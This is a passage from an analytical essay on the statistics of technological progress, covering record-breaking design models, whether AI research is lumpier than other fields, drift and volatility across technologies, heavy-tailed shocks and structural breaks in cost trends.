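Here ε is a random variable with that exponential distribution. If the number of draws grows by 6% a year and α is 1.5, performance grows by about 4% a year on average.

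In this formula, the noise term doesn't grow over time, so performance stays near a trend set by the number of draws. If a lucky design doubles performance and α is 1.5, each later draw has only 35% of the previous chance of setting a record. A big jump should therefore be followed by a long wait for the next record, and progress should return to the old trend. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest that it doesn't return, because a random walk forecasts costs better than a fixed trend.

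Letting researchers build on the best existing design is a small change to the model that fixes this. The whole distribution of new designs then improves along with the best one, and the chance of a record stays constant. The log gains still have an exponential tail but are now permanent. This version gives a random walk and is also more realistic, since few engineers start from scratch.

However, Jones shows that thin-tailed draws can also produce steady growth if ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. If recipes' performance follows an exponential distribution, the performance of the best of K recipes grows in proportion to ln K, so the performance of the best of all 2^N recipes grows in proportion to N. Performance then grows by a steady percentage if researchers increase the number of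 ingredients by a steady percentage.

With exponential draws, each new record adds the same absolute amount on average, so the relative improvement shrinks as technology advances. After K draws it is about 1/ln K, which is 7% after a million draws and 0.14% after trying every combination of 1,000 ingredients. With power-law draws, the average relative improvement never shrinks.

Jones counts ideas to test whether they are getting smaller. Steady growth requires only a constant number of ideas each year if they remain large, but a rising number if they get smaller. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased substantially. This supports the view that ideas are getting smaller, but patent counts are a weak test because, as Kogan and colleagues point out, they often change with new regulations or changes in the patent office's resources.

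### Whether AI research is lumpier than other research

Some researchers worry that a single AI project could suddenly leap far ahead of all the others. In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this would require AI progress to be unusually lumpy, meaning that a few large advances would matter far more than they do in other fields. He argued that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements.

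Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is much lumpier than other fields. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives most fields nearly the same distribution, which is close to lognormal. If machine learning were much lumpier, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. Hanson expected no large difference but had not tested this prediction.

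The debate was partly about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games and quickly surpassed all earlier programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance suddenly, considered it evidence for that view. Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change estimates of the whole distribution, just as one large earthquake doesn't show that earthquakes in general have become larger. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Hanson's reply is reasonable if the distribution already allows for such advances, but a forecaster who had assumed thin tails should revise that assumption after seeing one.

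Hanson's claim about small improvements is hard to reconcile with the data on returns, where the top tenth of inventions usually accounts for well over half the value. The claim is easier to defend when applied to whole fields. In a field with 10,000 inventions, the top tenth is still 1,000, and no single team is likely to make most of them.

Hanson acknowledges a weakness in the citation test, which is that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. Every field would have the same distribution of citations, however lumpy its progress. Hanson thinks this would be a surprising coincidence and wants to see clear evidence for it.

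There are good reasons to take this possibility seriously. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* explains the distribution of patent citations by two habits: inventors tend to cite patents that already have many citations, and they gradually stop citing old ones. Such habits could give different fields similar citation curves even if their advances differed greatly in size. Silverberg and Verspagen's tail indices also show that citations can greatly understate inequality in value. Hanson suggested comparing patent values across fields as a more direct test. This seems better, although differences in market size would affect it too.

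Another objection is that many small advances can combine to produce a large jump, as they did in the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone produced an explosion, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons. Citations to the individual papers could look ordinary in such a case, because the jump comes from crossing a threshold when the advances are combined, not from the size of any one advance.

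## How much improvement rates and volatility differ between technologies

A 20% fall in cost within a year would equal about ten years of progress for primary aluminium but would be a rather slow year for transistors. Whether it counts as a jump depends on the technology's drift and volatility, which both vary widely. The examples below come from Farmer and Lafond, except for solar modules, which come from a longer record used by Lafond and colleagues.

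| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | −0.12 | 0.15 | 11% | 5.7 years |
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 35 years |

(The milk series tracks a measure of performance, so its last two columns give the equivalent fall in cost.)

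A wide gap separates fast technologies from slow ones. Only five of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies have a drift above 0.3 in absolute value: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 are at about 0.12 or less. DNA sequencing has the fastest rate, but the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 annual changes, which gives it a standard error of 0.24.

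### Rates in other collections

Performance measures show a similar spread. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that the 28 domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* improve by 0.03 to 0.65 log units a year, which is 3% for the slowest domain and 92% for the fastest.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extend the comparison to 1,757 domains, which together cover nearly all US patents. They predicted each domain's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network, without measuring performance in most domains. They fitted this relationship to 30 domains with measured rates.

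MIT News reports in *A comprehensive study of technological change* that the rates in the published version range from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216% for a type of information-exchange system. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips are based on software and algorithms.

The slow end of this distribution is more trustworthy than the fast end. A prediction of 216% is far above any rate in the 28 measured domains, so it relies on the relationship with patents holding well outside the data. It is also hard to check, because researchers have rarely measured performance in software over long periods. The method predicts only the average rate, not the volatility, so it can't show on its own whether a fast-improving domain has larger jumps.

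### Why some technologies improve faster

The number of people working on a technology and the amount factories make of it explain only part of the difference in improvement rates. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative production doubled roughly every two years for both solar modules and wind turbines, but each doubling went with a 23% fall in price for solar and only 5% for wind. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found no clear relationship between the number of patents in a domain and its rate of improvement. They did find that domains improve faster if their patents soon attract many citations, though they warn that the citations themselves do not cause the progress.

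The design of a technology may matter more. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of components, where changing one affects some of the others. To attempt an improvement, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every component it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of that group falls.

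A change to a component is much less likely to lower costs if that component affects others. Suppose every component's cost has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum, and new costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that maximum. A change to a component that affects no others then has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering its cost. If the component affects two others, all three get new costs, and the chance that their total falls is about 1 in 220.

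When every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, cost falls with the number of attempts as:

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost when d is 1 but lowers it by only 21% when d is 3. If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, γd would be 2.6 for solar modules and 14 for wind turbines.

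The same model may also explain why some technologies improve erratically. If some components are harder to improve than others, the slowest ones eventually make up most of the cost. If several are equally slow, their improvements average out and total cost falls steadily, but if a single component is slowest, total cost stays nearly flat until a rare improvement to that component causes a large drop. In this model, volatility therefore depends partly on how evenly costs are spread across components.

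Basnet and Magee add a second cause, which is how strongly performance responds to a change in a design. They estimate that the amount of computation per unit of volume rises with the cube of any reduction in a chip's feature size, so making features 10% smaller improves performance by 37%. Making a combustion engine 10% larger improves its power per unit of volume by 10% at most. In their model:

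improvement rate = scaling × growth rate of ideas / interactions

Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling, the exponent that links performance to size, would account for a factor of three or four. That leaves a factor of about two for interactions, the number of components that a change affects, or for other causes. Basnet and Magee use patents to test the role of interactions in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017). Their 2016 paper mentions the main result, a strong correlation between a domain's improvement rate and the inverse of its level of interactions.

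A technology's measured rate of improvement also depends on what researchers count as part of it. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, study plants that split water to make hydrogen. Factories mass-produce the core device, which could get cheaper worldwide as production grows. Supporting equipment, design and construction make up most of a plant's cost, and experience with solar power suggests that these costs fall more slowly. Cost data for the core device could therefore show much faster progress than cost data for the whole plant. They compare different assumptions about future costs but do not estimate how much these costs vary from year to year.

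### Why faster technologies are noisier

Volatility tends to rise with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to their 53 technologies:

K = 0.02 + 0.76|μ|

The line explains 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), with standard errors of 0.008 for the intercept and 0.04 for the slope. It predicts a volatility of 0.035 when the magnitude of a technology's drift is 0.02, and 0.40 when it is 0.5.

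Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relation, but they suggest two possible interpretations. One is that investors trade off risk against return. They may accept erratic progress only when it is fast on average, so technologies that are both slow and erratic would receive little money. The other is that whatever makes a technology improve faster also makes its progress more erratic.

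In Basnet and Magee's model, all the randomness comes from a pool of ideas that every technology shares. Scaling and interactions amplify the pool's growth and its fluctuations by the same factor, so volatility should be proportional to drift. Basnet and Magee cite Farmer and Lafond's result as support, but their model produces far too little noise. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 ideas. If 5,000 pairs of ideas are tried in a year, each with a 25% chance of combining successfully as in their simulations, volatility would be only about 2% of drift, whereas in the real data the two are usually of similar size. The shared pool also implies that all technologies should have their good years at the same time.

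Farmer and Lafond fitted a curve to the logarithms of volatility and drift, and found that volatility rose less than proportionally, as drift to the power of 0.72 (standard error 0.06). In the model of record-breaking designs, a technology that sets r records a year has a volatility of √(2/r) times its drift. Volatility is then proportional to drift if faster technologies gain more from each record, but rises only with the square root of drift if they set records more often, because the gains from more records average out better. The fitted exponent is between 0.5 and 1, which would fit a mixture of the two, but it is weak evidence because errors in the estimated drifts tend to lower it and the choice of technologies also affects it.

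### How much of the relation comes from selection

Farmer and Lafond's significance test removed technologies that improve slowly and have high volatility, such as US corn, onshore gas pipelines and refined cane sugar. Including them would weaken the relation between improvement rate and volatility. Corn and gas pipelines both have a drift of −0.02, for which the fitted line predicts a volatility of 0.035, but their actual volatilities are 0.17 and 0.14.

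The test can create a relation between drift and volatility where none exists. Suppose that the drifts of slow technologies are spread evenly between 0 and 0.12 in size, and their volatilities evenly between 0 and 0.17, whatever the drift. For a 15-year record, the test requires volatility to be below 2.8 times the drift. This removes about a quarter of these technologies, while Farmer and Lafond's test removed a fifth of theirs. A straight line fitted to volatility against drift for the rest has a slope of 0.5, although its R² is only 0.09.

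Luck adds to the effect. A noisy technology with little real improvement passes the test only if it happens to have a run of good years, which also makes its estimated drift too large.

The real relation among slow technologies is stronger than this, but much weaker than an R² of 0.87 suggests. Removing transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes from Lafond and colleagues' 51 technologies leaves 47, and a line fitted to those has a slope of about 0.7 and an R² of a little over a third. Selection could therefore produce much of the slope, but probably only a small part of the R².

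Selection cannot explain why the data contain no fast, steady technologies. A technology with a drift of −0.5 and a volatility of 0.05 would easily pass the test, yet none of the five fast technologies has a volatility below 0.2. This is the best evidence that faster-improving technologies really are more volatile. But it comes from only five records, four of them for electronics, so it is a weak basis for predicting the volatility of a fast technology in another field.

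### Converting years of progress into standard deviations

A jump of N years of progress has a surplus of N|μ|. Dividing this by the volatility that the fitted line predicts gives its size in standard deviations:

standard deviations = N|μ| / (0.02 + 0.76|μ|)

Ten years of progress in one year is therefore about 10 standard deviations for a technology whose drift has a magnitude of 0.1, but about 6 for one with a magnitude of 0.02. The constant 0.02 in the volatility formula raises volatility more, relative to drift, for slow technologies. For very fast technologies the constant hardly matters, and the same jump approaches a limit of 13 standard deviations.

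These are averages, and individual technologies can be far from the line. The table shows the same ten-year surplus for six of them.

| Technology | Improvement beyond the drift | Standard deviations, using the fitted line | Standard deviations, using its own volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corn | 1.2-fold | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Primary aluminium | 1.25-fold | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| US milk | 1.2-fold | 5.7 | 8.7 |
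| Solar modules | 3.4-fold | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| DRAM | 86-fold | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Transistors | 145-fold | 12.5 | 21 |

If shocks are Gaussian, then in about one year in eight, corn would improve by at least ten years' worth of progress more than its drift predicts. Such a jump can still be small, because corn's drift is so small that it may be zero. For transistors, ten years of progress would mean a 145-fold improvement on top of the usual annual one. Slow, erratic technologies can therefore have many jumps worth a decade of progress without ever improving dramatically, and excluding them from a database will make such jumps look rarer.

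### How pooling creates a heavy tail

Differences in volatility cause another problem when researchers pool the yearly changes of many technologies. The pooled distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian even if each technology's shocks are Gaussian, because the steady technologies supply most of the small changes and the volatile ones nearly all the large ones.

Suppose that 90% of the changes come from technologies with a volatility of 0.07 and 10% from technologies with a volatility of 0.30. This is roughly the situation in Farmer and Lafond's data, where computer hardware supplies 11% of the annual changes. After subtracting each technology's drift, the combined variance is:

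0.9 × 0.07² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0134

The combined standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.116. The chance of an improvement more than x beyond the drift is:

P(surplus > x) = 0.9 × Q(x / 0.07) + 0.1 × Q(x / 0.30)

Here Q(z) is the chance that a Gaussian variable is more than z standard deviations above its average. For a surplus of four combined standard deviations, x is 0.463. A surplus that large is 6.6 standard deviations for the steady technologies, which practically never happens, but only 1.5 for the volatile ones, which happens about 6% of the time. The combined chance is therefore about 0.6%, or 1 in 160.

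| Surplus, in combined standard deviations | Chance in the combined data | Chance under a Gaussian with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 970 | 1 in a billion |

A researcher could easily mistake this distribution for a power law. A power law has the same tail index throughout, but here the apparent index rises from 1.9 between two and four standard deviations to 4.4 between four and six, and to 8 between six and eight. In a database of 949 changes, we would expect only about one beyond six standard deviations, so a researcher could hardly detect the difference.

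Measuring jumps in years of progress only partly solves this problem. Among Lafond and colleagues' technologies, volatility varies by a factor of about 24. Dividing volatility by drift narrows the range to a factor of about eight, from 0.45 years of progress for geothermal electricity to 3.6 for primary aluminium. A list of jumps in these units will still over-represent technologies with high volatility relative to their drift.

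Tests for heavy-tailed shocks should divide each technology's changes by its own volatility before combining them. This removes the heavy tails that come from combining technologies with different volatilities, but not those that arise when a single technology's volatility changes over time, because its record then mixes calm and turbulent years.

The combined distribution gives a forecaster the right odds only when a technology's volatility is unknown. In the example, a surplus of 0.463 log units has a 1 in 160 chance for a technology picked at random, but about 1 in 16 for a volatile one and almost none for a steady one. Even a few years of data can show which group a technology belongs to, because typical yearly shocks are about four times as large in the volatile group as in the steady one.

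## Whether annual changes are Gaussian or heavy-tailed

Pooling technologies with different volatilities can make yearly shocks look heavy-tailed even if each technology's shocks are Gaussian, so a test for heavy tails has to divide each change by that technology's own volatility. No published study seems to do this for a large collection of technologies. The evidence consists of a simulation by Farmer and Lafond, some counts of large gains in electronic components, and better-studied data on firms and countries.

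### What a fair test needs

The rescaled change is:

z = (log change − μ) / K

If shocks are Gaussian and μ and K are known, the z values of all technologies follow the same Gaussian, with a standard deviation of one.

In practice, μ and K come from the same short record as the changes, which limits how large z can be. A record needs at least 18 annual changes for z to exceed four, and only 17 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 records are that long. Those 17 contain 497 of the 949 changes.

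A better method rescales each change using only the other years of its record. If the shocks are Gaussian and the record has m changes, the rescaled change follows a Student t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom, after a small correction for the error in the average. For a record of 14 changes, the rescaled change exceeds four about once in 1,100 years, compared with once in 32,000 for a Gaussian.

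The simplest measure of the tail is excess kurtosis, the average of z⁴ minus 3. For 949 independent Gaussian changes with known volatility, it should be zero, with a standard error of about 0.16. But it is very sensitive to single values, and one change of eight standard deviations among the 949 adds 4.3. Short records also bias it downwards. If K is estimated from the same 14 changes, Gaussian shocks give an average excess kurtosis of −0.4.

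A quantile plot sorts the annual changes from lowest to highest and plots them against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian data form a straight line, while heavy-tailed data bend away from it at both ends.

The Hill estimator measures the tail index directly. It uses the k largest values, z₁ to z_k, and the next largest value, u:

α = k / [ln(z₁/u) + ln(z₂/u) + … + ln(z_k/u)]

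If the largest values are far above u, the logarithms are large and the estimate of α is small. The formula assumes a power law, but it gives a finite number even when the data don't follow one.

Finally, a researcher can fit several distributions and compare their likelihoods, or how probable each makes the observed data. The usual candidates are the Gaussian, the Student t and the Laplace, which is two exponential curves back to back. Laplace tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but thinner than any power law's.

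The table shows what these methods would give on average for 1,000 independent changes with known volatility. The last column is the difference in log-likelihood between the true distribution and the best-fitting Gaussian.

| True distribution | Excess kurtosis | Hill estimate from the largest 5% | Log-likelihood advantage over a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 4.7 | – |
| Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | 2 | 3.5 | 21 |
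| Laplace | 3 | 3.1 | 72 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Infinite | 2.5 | 195 |

An advantage of 21 means the data are about a billion times as probable under the true distribution as under the Gaussian. A thousand clean changes would therefore be more than enough to show whether shocks are Gaussian.

The Hill estimates are much less useful because their sampling error is about 14%, which makes the Laplace distribution and the Student t with three degrees of freedom hard to tell apart. A researcher who got an estimate of 3.1 might report a power law with an index of about 3 even if the data came from a Laplace distribution, which has no power-law tail. A likelihood comparison avoids this mistake, but it ranks whole distributions and can't show whether the best-fitting one still holds beyond the largest change in the data.

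### Farmer and Lafond's simulation

Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with shocks from Student t distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom, then made forecasts the same way as in their hindcasts. Heavy-tailed shocks increased the average squared error mostly at short horizons and made little difference at long ones. They concluded that heavy tails are not the main reason real errors are larger than a simple random walk predicts, and that there is little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors.

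The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because average squared error is a poor measure of tails. When shocks are independent, a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance give the same average squared error.

The shape of the distribution matters only because Farmer and Lafond divide each error by a volatility estimated from the five latest changes. Suppose that one year in 20 is turbulent, and that shocks have a standard deviation of 0.33 in turbulent years and 0.07 in calm ones. The overall volatility is then 0.10. But 77% of five-year windows contain no turbulent year, and a forecaster using one of these would estimate a volatility of about 0.07. The expected square of next year's shock would then be about twice the estimated variance. Averaged over all windows, the part of the scaled squared error due to next year's shock is at least 1.5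 times as large as it would be with Gaussian shocks.

Heavy tails can't inflate the error in the estimated drift in the same way. If one of the five past changes contains a huge shock J, the estimated drift is off by J/5, but the estimated volatility also rises, to about J/√5, so the ratio of the two is about 0.45 however large J is. Future shocks account for 83% of the error variance one year ahead but only 20% twenty years ahead, when most of it comes from the drift error. This explains why the simulated heavy tails mattered mostly at short horizons.

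One and two years ahead, the real forecast errors are larger than the model predicts, even with a carry-over of 63%, though still within the range of its simulations. With a carry-over of 25%, the model fails at horizons of one to six years and is roughly acceptable beyond that.

Heavy tails could explain much of this gap. Farmer and Lafond simulated heavy tails only in a random walk without carry-over, so they did not test heavy tails and carry-over together. A model with modest carry-over and heavy-tailed shocks may fit the errors about as well as their Gaussian model with strong carry-over. Other explanations are possible, such as volatility that changes over time.

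Farmer and Lafond's comparison of the scaled errors with a Student t distribution is also a weak test of the tails, because it uses differences in cumulative probability, which are tiny there. With four degrees of freedom, the chance of a scaled error above 8 is about 1 in 1,500. If the real chance were three times as high, the cumulative probability at 8 would differ by only 0.0013, which the comparison would hardly detect.

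Estimating the tail index of these scaled errors would not help much either, because estimating volatility from only five changes itself creates a power-law tail. Occasionally the five changes are nearly equal, so the estimated volatility is close to zero and the scaled error is enormous. The chance that the estimate falls below a small value ε is proportional to ε⁴, which gives the scaled errors a tail index of 4 even with Gaussian shocks. The index would still be 4 if the shocks had a tail index of 7, and would fall only to 3 if they had an index of 3.

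False positives would also outnumber real jumps. Even if shocks were Gaussian, the 684 one-year forecasts should produce about seven apparent four-standard-deviation improvements. If shocks followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, only about two would really be that large.

Lafond and colleagues found a slight mismatch with the Student t even in simulations with Gaussian shocks and strong carry-over, so a poor match would not have been clear evidence for heavy tails either.

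Farmer and Lafond's results therefore support using Gaussian shocks to forecast costs ten or twenty years ahead, but they are weak evidence about the chance of a very large jump in a single year.

### How many extreme years the data should contain

Even a perfect test would have to rely on few extreme years. The table shows the expected number of improvements larger than a given size in 1,000 technology-years, assuming that all four distributions have the same variance and that the volatility is known.

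| Distribution | Beyond 3 standard deviations | Beyond 4 | Beyond 6 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | Practically 0 |
| Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Laplace | 7.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Suppose a researcher finds two improvements beyond four standard deviations. The chance of this is 20%, 27% and 22% under the three heavier-tailed distributions, at least 400 times the chance under the Gaussian. The finding would nearly rule out Gaussian shocks, but it wouldn't show which of the three alternatives is right, because their chances are so similar.

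Finding no changes beyond four standard deviations would be less informative. The chance of this is 35% under a Student t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, 17% under a Laplace distribution and 5% under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The 5% figure is too low for the real data if the researcher estimates each volatility from the whole record. Only the 497 changes in long records can then exceed four standard deviations, so the chance of finding none is at least 22%.

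The choice between the heavier-tailed distributions matters most for the largest jumps. Ten years of extra progress in one year is a jump of about 8 standard deviations for solar modules and 12 for DRAM. The Student t with three degrees of freedom makes a jump of more than ten standard deviations almost 600 times as likely as the Laplace distribution does. Such a jump would still be unlikely in 1,000 technology-years under either distribution.

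More data would help for changes of intermediate size. In 5,000 technology-years, we would expect about five improvements beyond six standard deviations under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, but only about 0.5 under a Laplace distribution. The years would have to be fairly independent, however, and most of the chemical records cover the same decades and depend on similar raw materials, so a single change in the price of oil could produce many large changes at once.

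### Large gains in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong's component catalogues could supply some of the missing data. Their panel of 204 capabilities contains 2,449 capability-years, more than twice as many as in Farmer and Lafond's data. Their study focuses on when advances occur, but their counts also give a rough idea of the tail.

Across the 29 hand-picked capabilities, at least 77 gains exceeded 0.10 in base-10 logarithms (a 26% improvement) and 18 exceeded 0.40 (a 2.5-fold improvement). A power law with an index of 1.05 matches both counts. An exponential distribution also matches them if the gains above 0.10 exceed that threshold by an average of 0.21. The power law predicts that about seven of the 18 largest gains were at least tenfold, while the exponential predicts about one.

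Counting the tenfold gains would therefore help distinguish these two curves, but differences in volatility between capabilities and the use of a running maximum would still distort the tail. A better test would use the raw yearly percentiles and rescale each capability separately.

### Heavy tails in forecast errors, firms and countries

Other economic data give some idea of what to expect, but forecast errors are hard to interpret. Farmer and Lafond cite a 1994 study by Shlyakhter and colleagues that used past trends to judge the credibility of projections for the US energy sector. Large errors in such projections may come from overconfidence rather than heavy-tailed shocks. If forecasters state only half of the real uncertainty, a surprise of four stated standard deviations is really a surprise of two, and its probability is 1 in 44 rather than 1 in 32,000. Forecasts can also be biased.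 According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Productivity data are closer to technological progress. In *Measuring productivity dispersion*, Yang, Heinrich and colleagues, including Lafond and Farmer (2019), fitted a Lévy alpha-stable distribution to data on about nine million European firms from 2006 to 2015. This family of distributions includes the Gaussian, and all its other members have power-law tails with an index below 2. Sums of many independent quantities with infinite variance approach a member of this family, just as sums of quantities with finite variance approach a Gaussian.

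Yang and colleagues estimate a tail index of 1.3 for the level of productivity in four countries. An index below 2 means the theoretical variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample keeps growing with its size. With an index of 1.3, a sample 100 times larger has a standard deviation about 3.5 times as large on average. Yearly changes in productivity, measured in euros per worker, also appear to have infinite variance. Yang and colleagues mention that Gaffeo found in 2008 that productivity growth in US industries had a tail index below 2.

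If log changes in technology costs had infinite variance, volatility would be meaningless, because estimates of it would keep growing as records got longer. But the European results depend on how growth is measured. When Yang and colleagues used log growth rates, as studies of technology do, a distribution with thinner, exponential-type tails fitted slightly better than the Lévy distribution. The firms also differ in volatility, so pooling them exaggerates how heavy the tails are.

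In *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) tested whether differences in volatility between companies explain the heavy tails in the annual sales growth of listed US companies. They simulated Gaussian shocks with a volatility that depends on company size, because larger companies have steadier growth. The mixture had heavy tails, but not heavy enough to match the data. They then divided each company's growth by its own volatility, and the tails were still heavier than a Gaussian's.

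This remained true for the largest companies, whose sales combine many products and customers. If a company consisted of many equal, independent parts, its growth should be close to Gaussian, and a company 10,000 times as large should have a hundredth of the volatility. In fact, volatility only falls to about a sixth. Moran and colleagues also find that the tails get thinner only slowly over longer periods. These results weaken the argument that technology costs must be Gaussian because they average over many small causes.

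*A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates* describes firm growth rates with a distribution that has a Laplace-like centre and power-law tails. In this model, young, small firms with one or a few products account for most of the extreme rates. If young technologies resemble young firms, this strengthens the concern that cost databases start too late to include the largest jumps.

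Data on countries avoid pooling altogether. Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2006), in *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?*, studied growth in GDP and industrial production within individual OECD countries. They fitted a family of distributions whose density is proportional to:

exp(−|x/a|^b / b)

Here x is the deviation from average growth, a sets the width of the distribution and b sets its shape. Smaller values of b give heavier tails. The Gaussian has b = 2 and the Laplace distribution has b = 1. Fagiolo and colleagues found Laplace distributions for many countries, including the United States. The tails remained heavy after they allowed for outliers, autocorrelation and changes in volatility over time.

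Even these longer records provide little evidence about the far tail. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) criticizes another study for fitting a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student t with one degree of freedom, to individual countries' growth using at most 61 data points per country. The largest 5% of a 61-point record is only three points, and most technology records are far shorter.

The results for firms and countries make moderately heavy tails more plausible than Gaussian ones for technologies. The case for infinite variance is weak once the data are in logarithms. If technology shocks follow a Laplace distribution, the chance of an improvement at least four standard deviations above the drift is about 1 in 570 each year, 55 times the chance under a Gaussian distribution.

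## Whether a tail event can be told from a structural break

Estimates of how heavy the tail is assume that every large change comes from one unchanging process. If some of those changes are structural breaks, the estimates partly reflect the breaks rather than the tail. Treating even one year as a break can matter a great deal, as leaving out 2008 lowers the volatility of DNA sequencing costs from 0.83 to 0.47.

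### Four events that begin the same way

A sudden fall in cost can be the start of any of four patterns. A temporary outlier reverses, as when a glut lowers the price for a year. A shift in level is permanent, but progress then continues at its old pace. A change in drift gives progress a new average pace, while a change in volatility leaves the average pace the same but makes both good and bad years more extreme.

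Here are the log changes of a cost that normally falls by 0.10 a year, with the event in year 3:

| Event | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary outlier | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shift in level | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Change in drift | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Change in volatility | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

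The rows are identical up to year 3, so at that point an observer could tell them apart only with outside information, such as news of a price war or a new production process.

Because shocks in a random walk are permanent, a shock of J in year s stays in the series from then on:

y_t = y_0 + μt + J + (the sum of all other shocks)

Someone who thinks that the level broke by J in year s would write exactly the same equation. No test on the series can separate a large permanent shock from a one-time break in level, because the two produce the same numbers. They differ only in what they imply about other years. A heavy-tailed process should keep producing such jumps at a steady rate, whereas a break has its own cause and may never happen again. (In a step model, all progress consists of level shifts.)

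Researchers can't tell tail events from structural breaks by removing the breaks before they estimate the tail. If they label the largest changes as breaks and delete them, the remaining changes will have thin tails whatever the original distribution was.

### Broken trends that pass for random walks

If technologies follow fixed trends instead, ordinary deviations fade, and a permanent shift is a different kind of event from them. Economists have argued for decades over which model describes national economies. They test for a "unit root", which means that shocks never fade, as in a random walk, by checking whether a series that is above its trend line tends to fall back towards it.

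A single break can make these tests give the wrong result. Suppose log performance rises by 0.10 a year for 20 years and then by 0.20 a year for another 20, with no noise. The best single straight line has a slope of 0.15. Performance is above that line for about the first ten years, below it for the next twenty and above it again for the last ten. In a test that assumes one line, these long deviations of up to 0.5 log units resemble a random walk.

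In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) proved that standard tests cannot reject a random walk in such cases, however long the record. He designed tests that allow one change in the level or slope of the trend under both hypotheses. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash or a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock, he rejected the random walk for most of the American economic series he examined. Apart from those two events, the fluctuations in these series appeared temporary.

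But Perron picked the two dates knowing what had happened. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, estimated the break date from the data, adjusted the test to account for this, and found less evidence against the random walk than Perron had.

The same ambiguity affects technology. The random walk forecasts costs better than a fixed trend does, but it would also do so if costs followed fixed trends that occasionally shifted. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, so a shift in level throws it off only once, while a fixed trend stays wrong for years.

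The yearly changes provide some evidence against this explanation. If deviations from a trend are brief and independent, a good year is usually followed by a worse one, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In most of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, the correlation is positive. Deviations that fade slowly are harder to rule out. If 80% of each deviation remains after a year, the correlation is only −0.1, and annual averaging adds positive correlation that could hide it.

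### How long a new drift takes to show

Suppose a technology's drift doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and its volatility is 0.10. The average of n changes after the break has a standard error of 0.10/√n. The difference to detect is 0.10, so the expected signal, in standard errors, is:

0.10 / (0.10/√n) = √n

If the forecaster already knows the old drift, the expected signal reaches two standard errors after four years, but random variation will keep the actual signal below that about half the time. They need about eight years of data for an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors.

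In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the old drift from m earlier changes, and the signal becomes:

1 / √(1/n + 1/m)

A break is even harder to detect when its date is unknown and has to be searched for. In a series without a break, the date that looks most like one will often show a difference of two standard errors by chance. For a search over the middle 70% of a long record, the threshold has to be about three standard errors to keep the false alarm rate that two gives for a date chosen in advance. The table gives the years of new data needed for the expected signal to reach each threshold.

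| Earlier changes | Date known in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Old drift known exactly | 4 | 9 |
| 40 | 5 | 12 |
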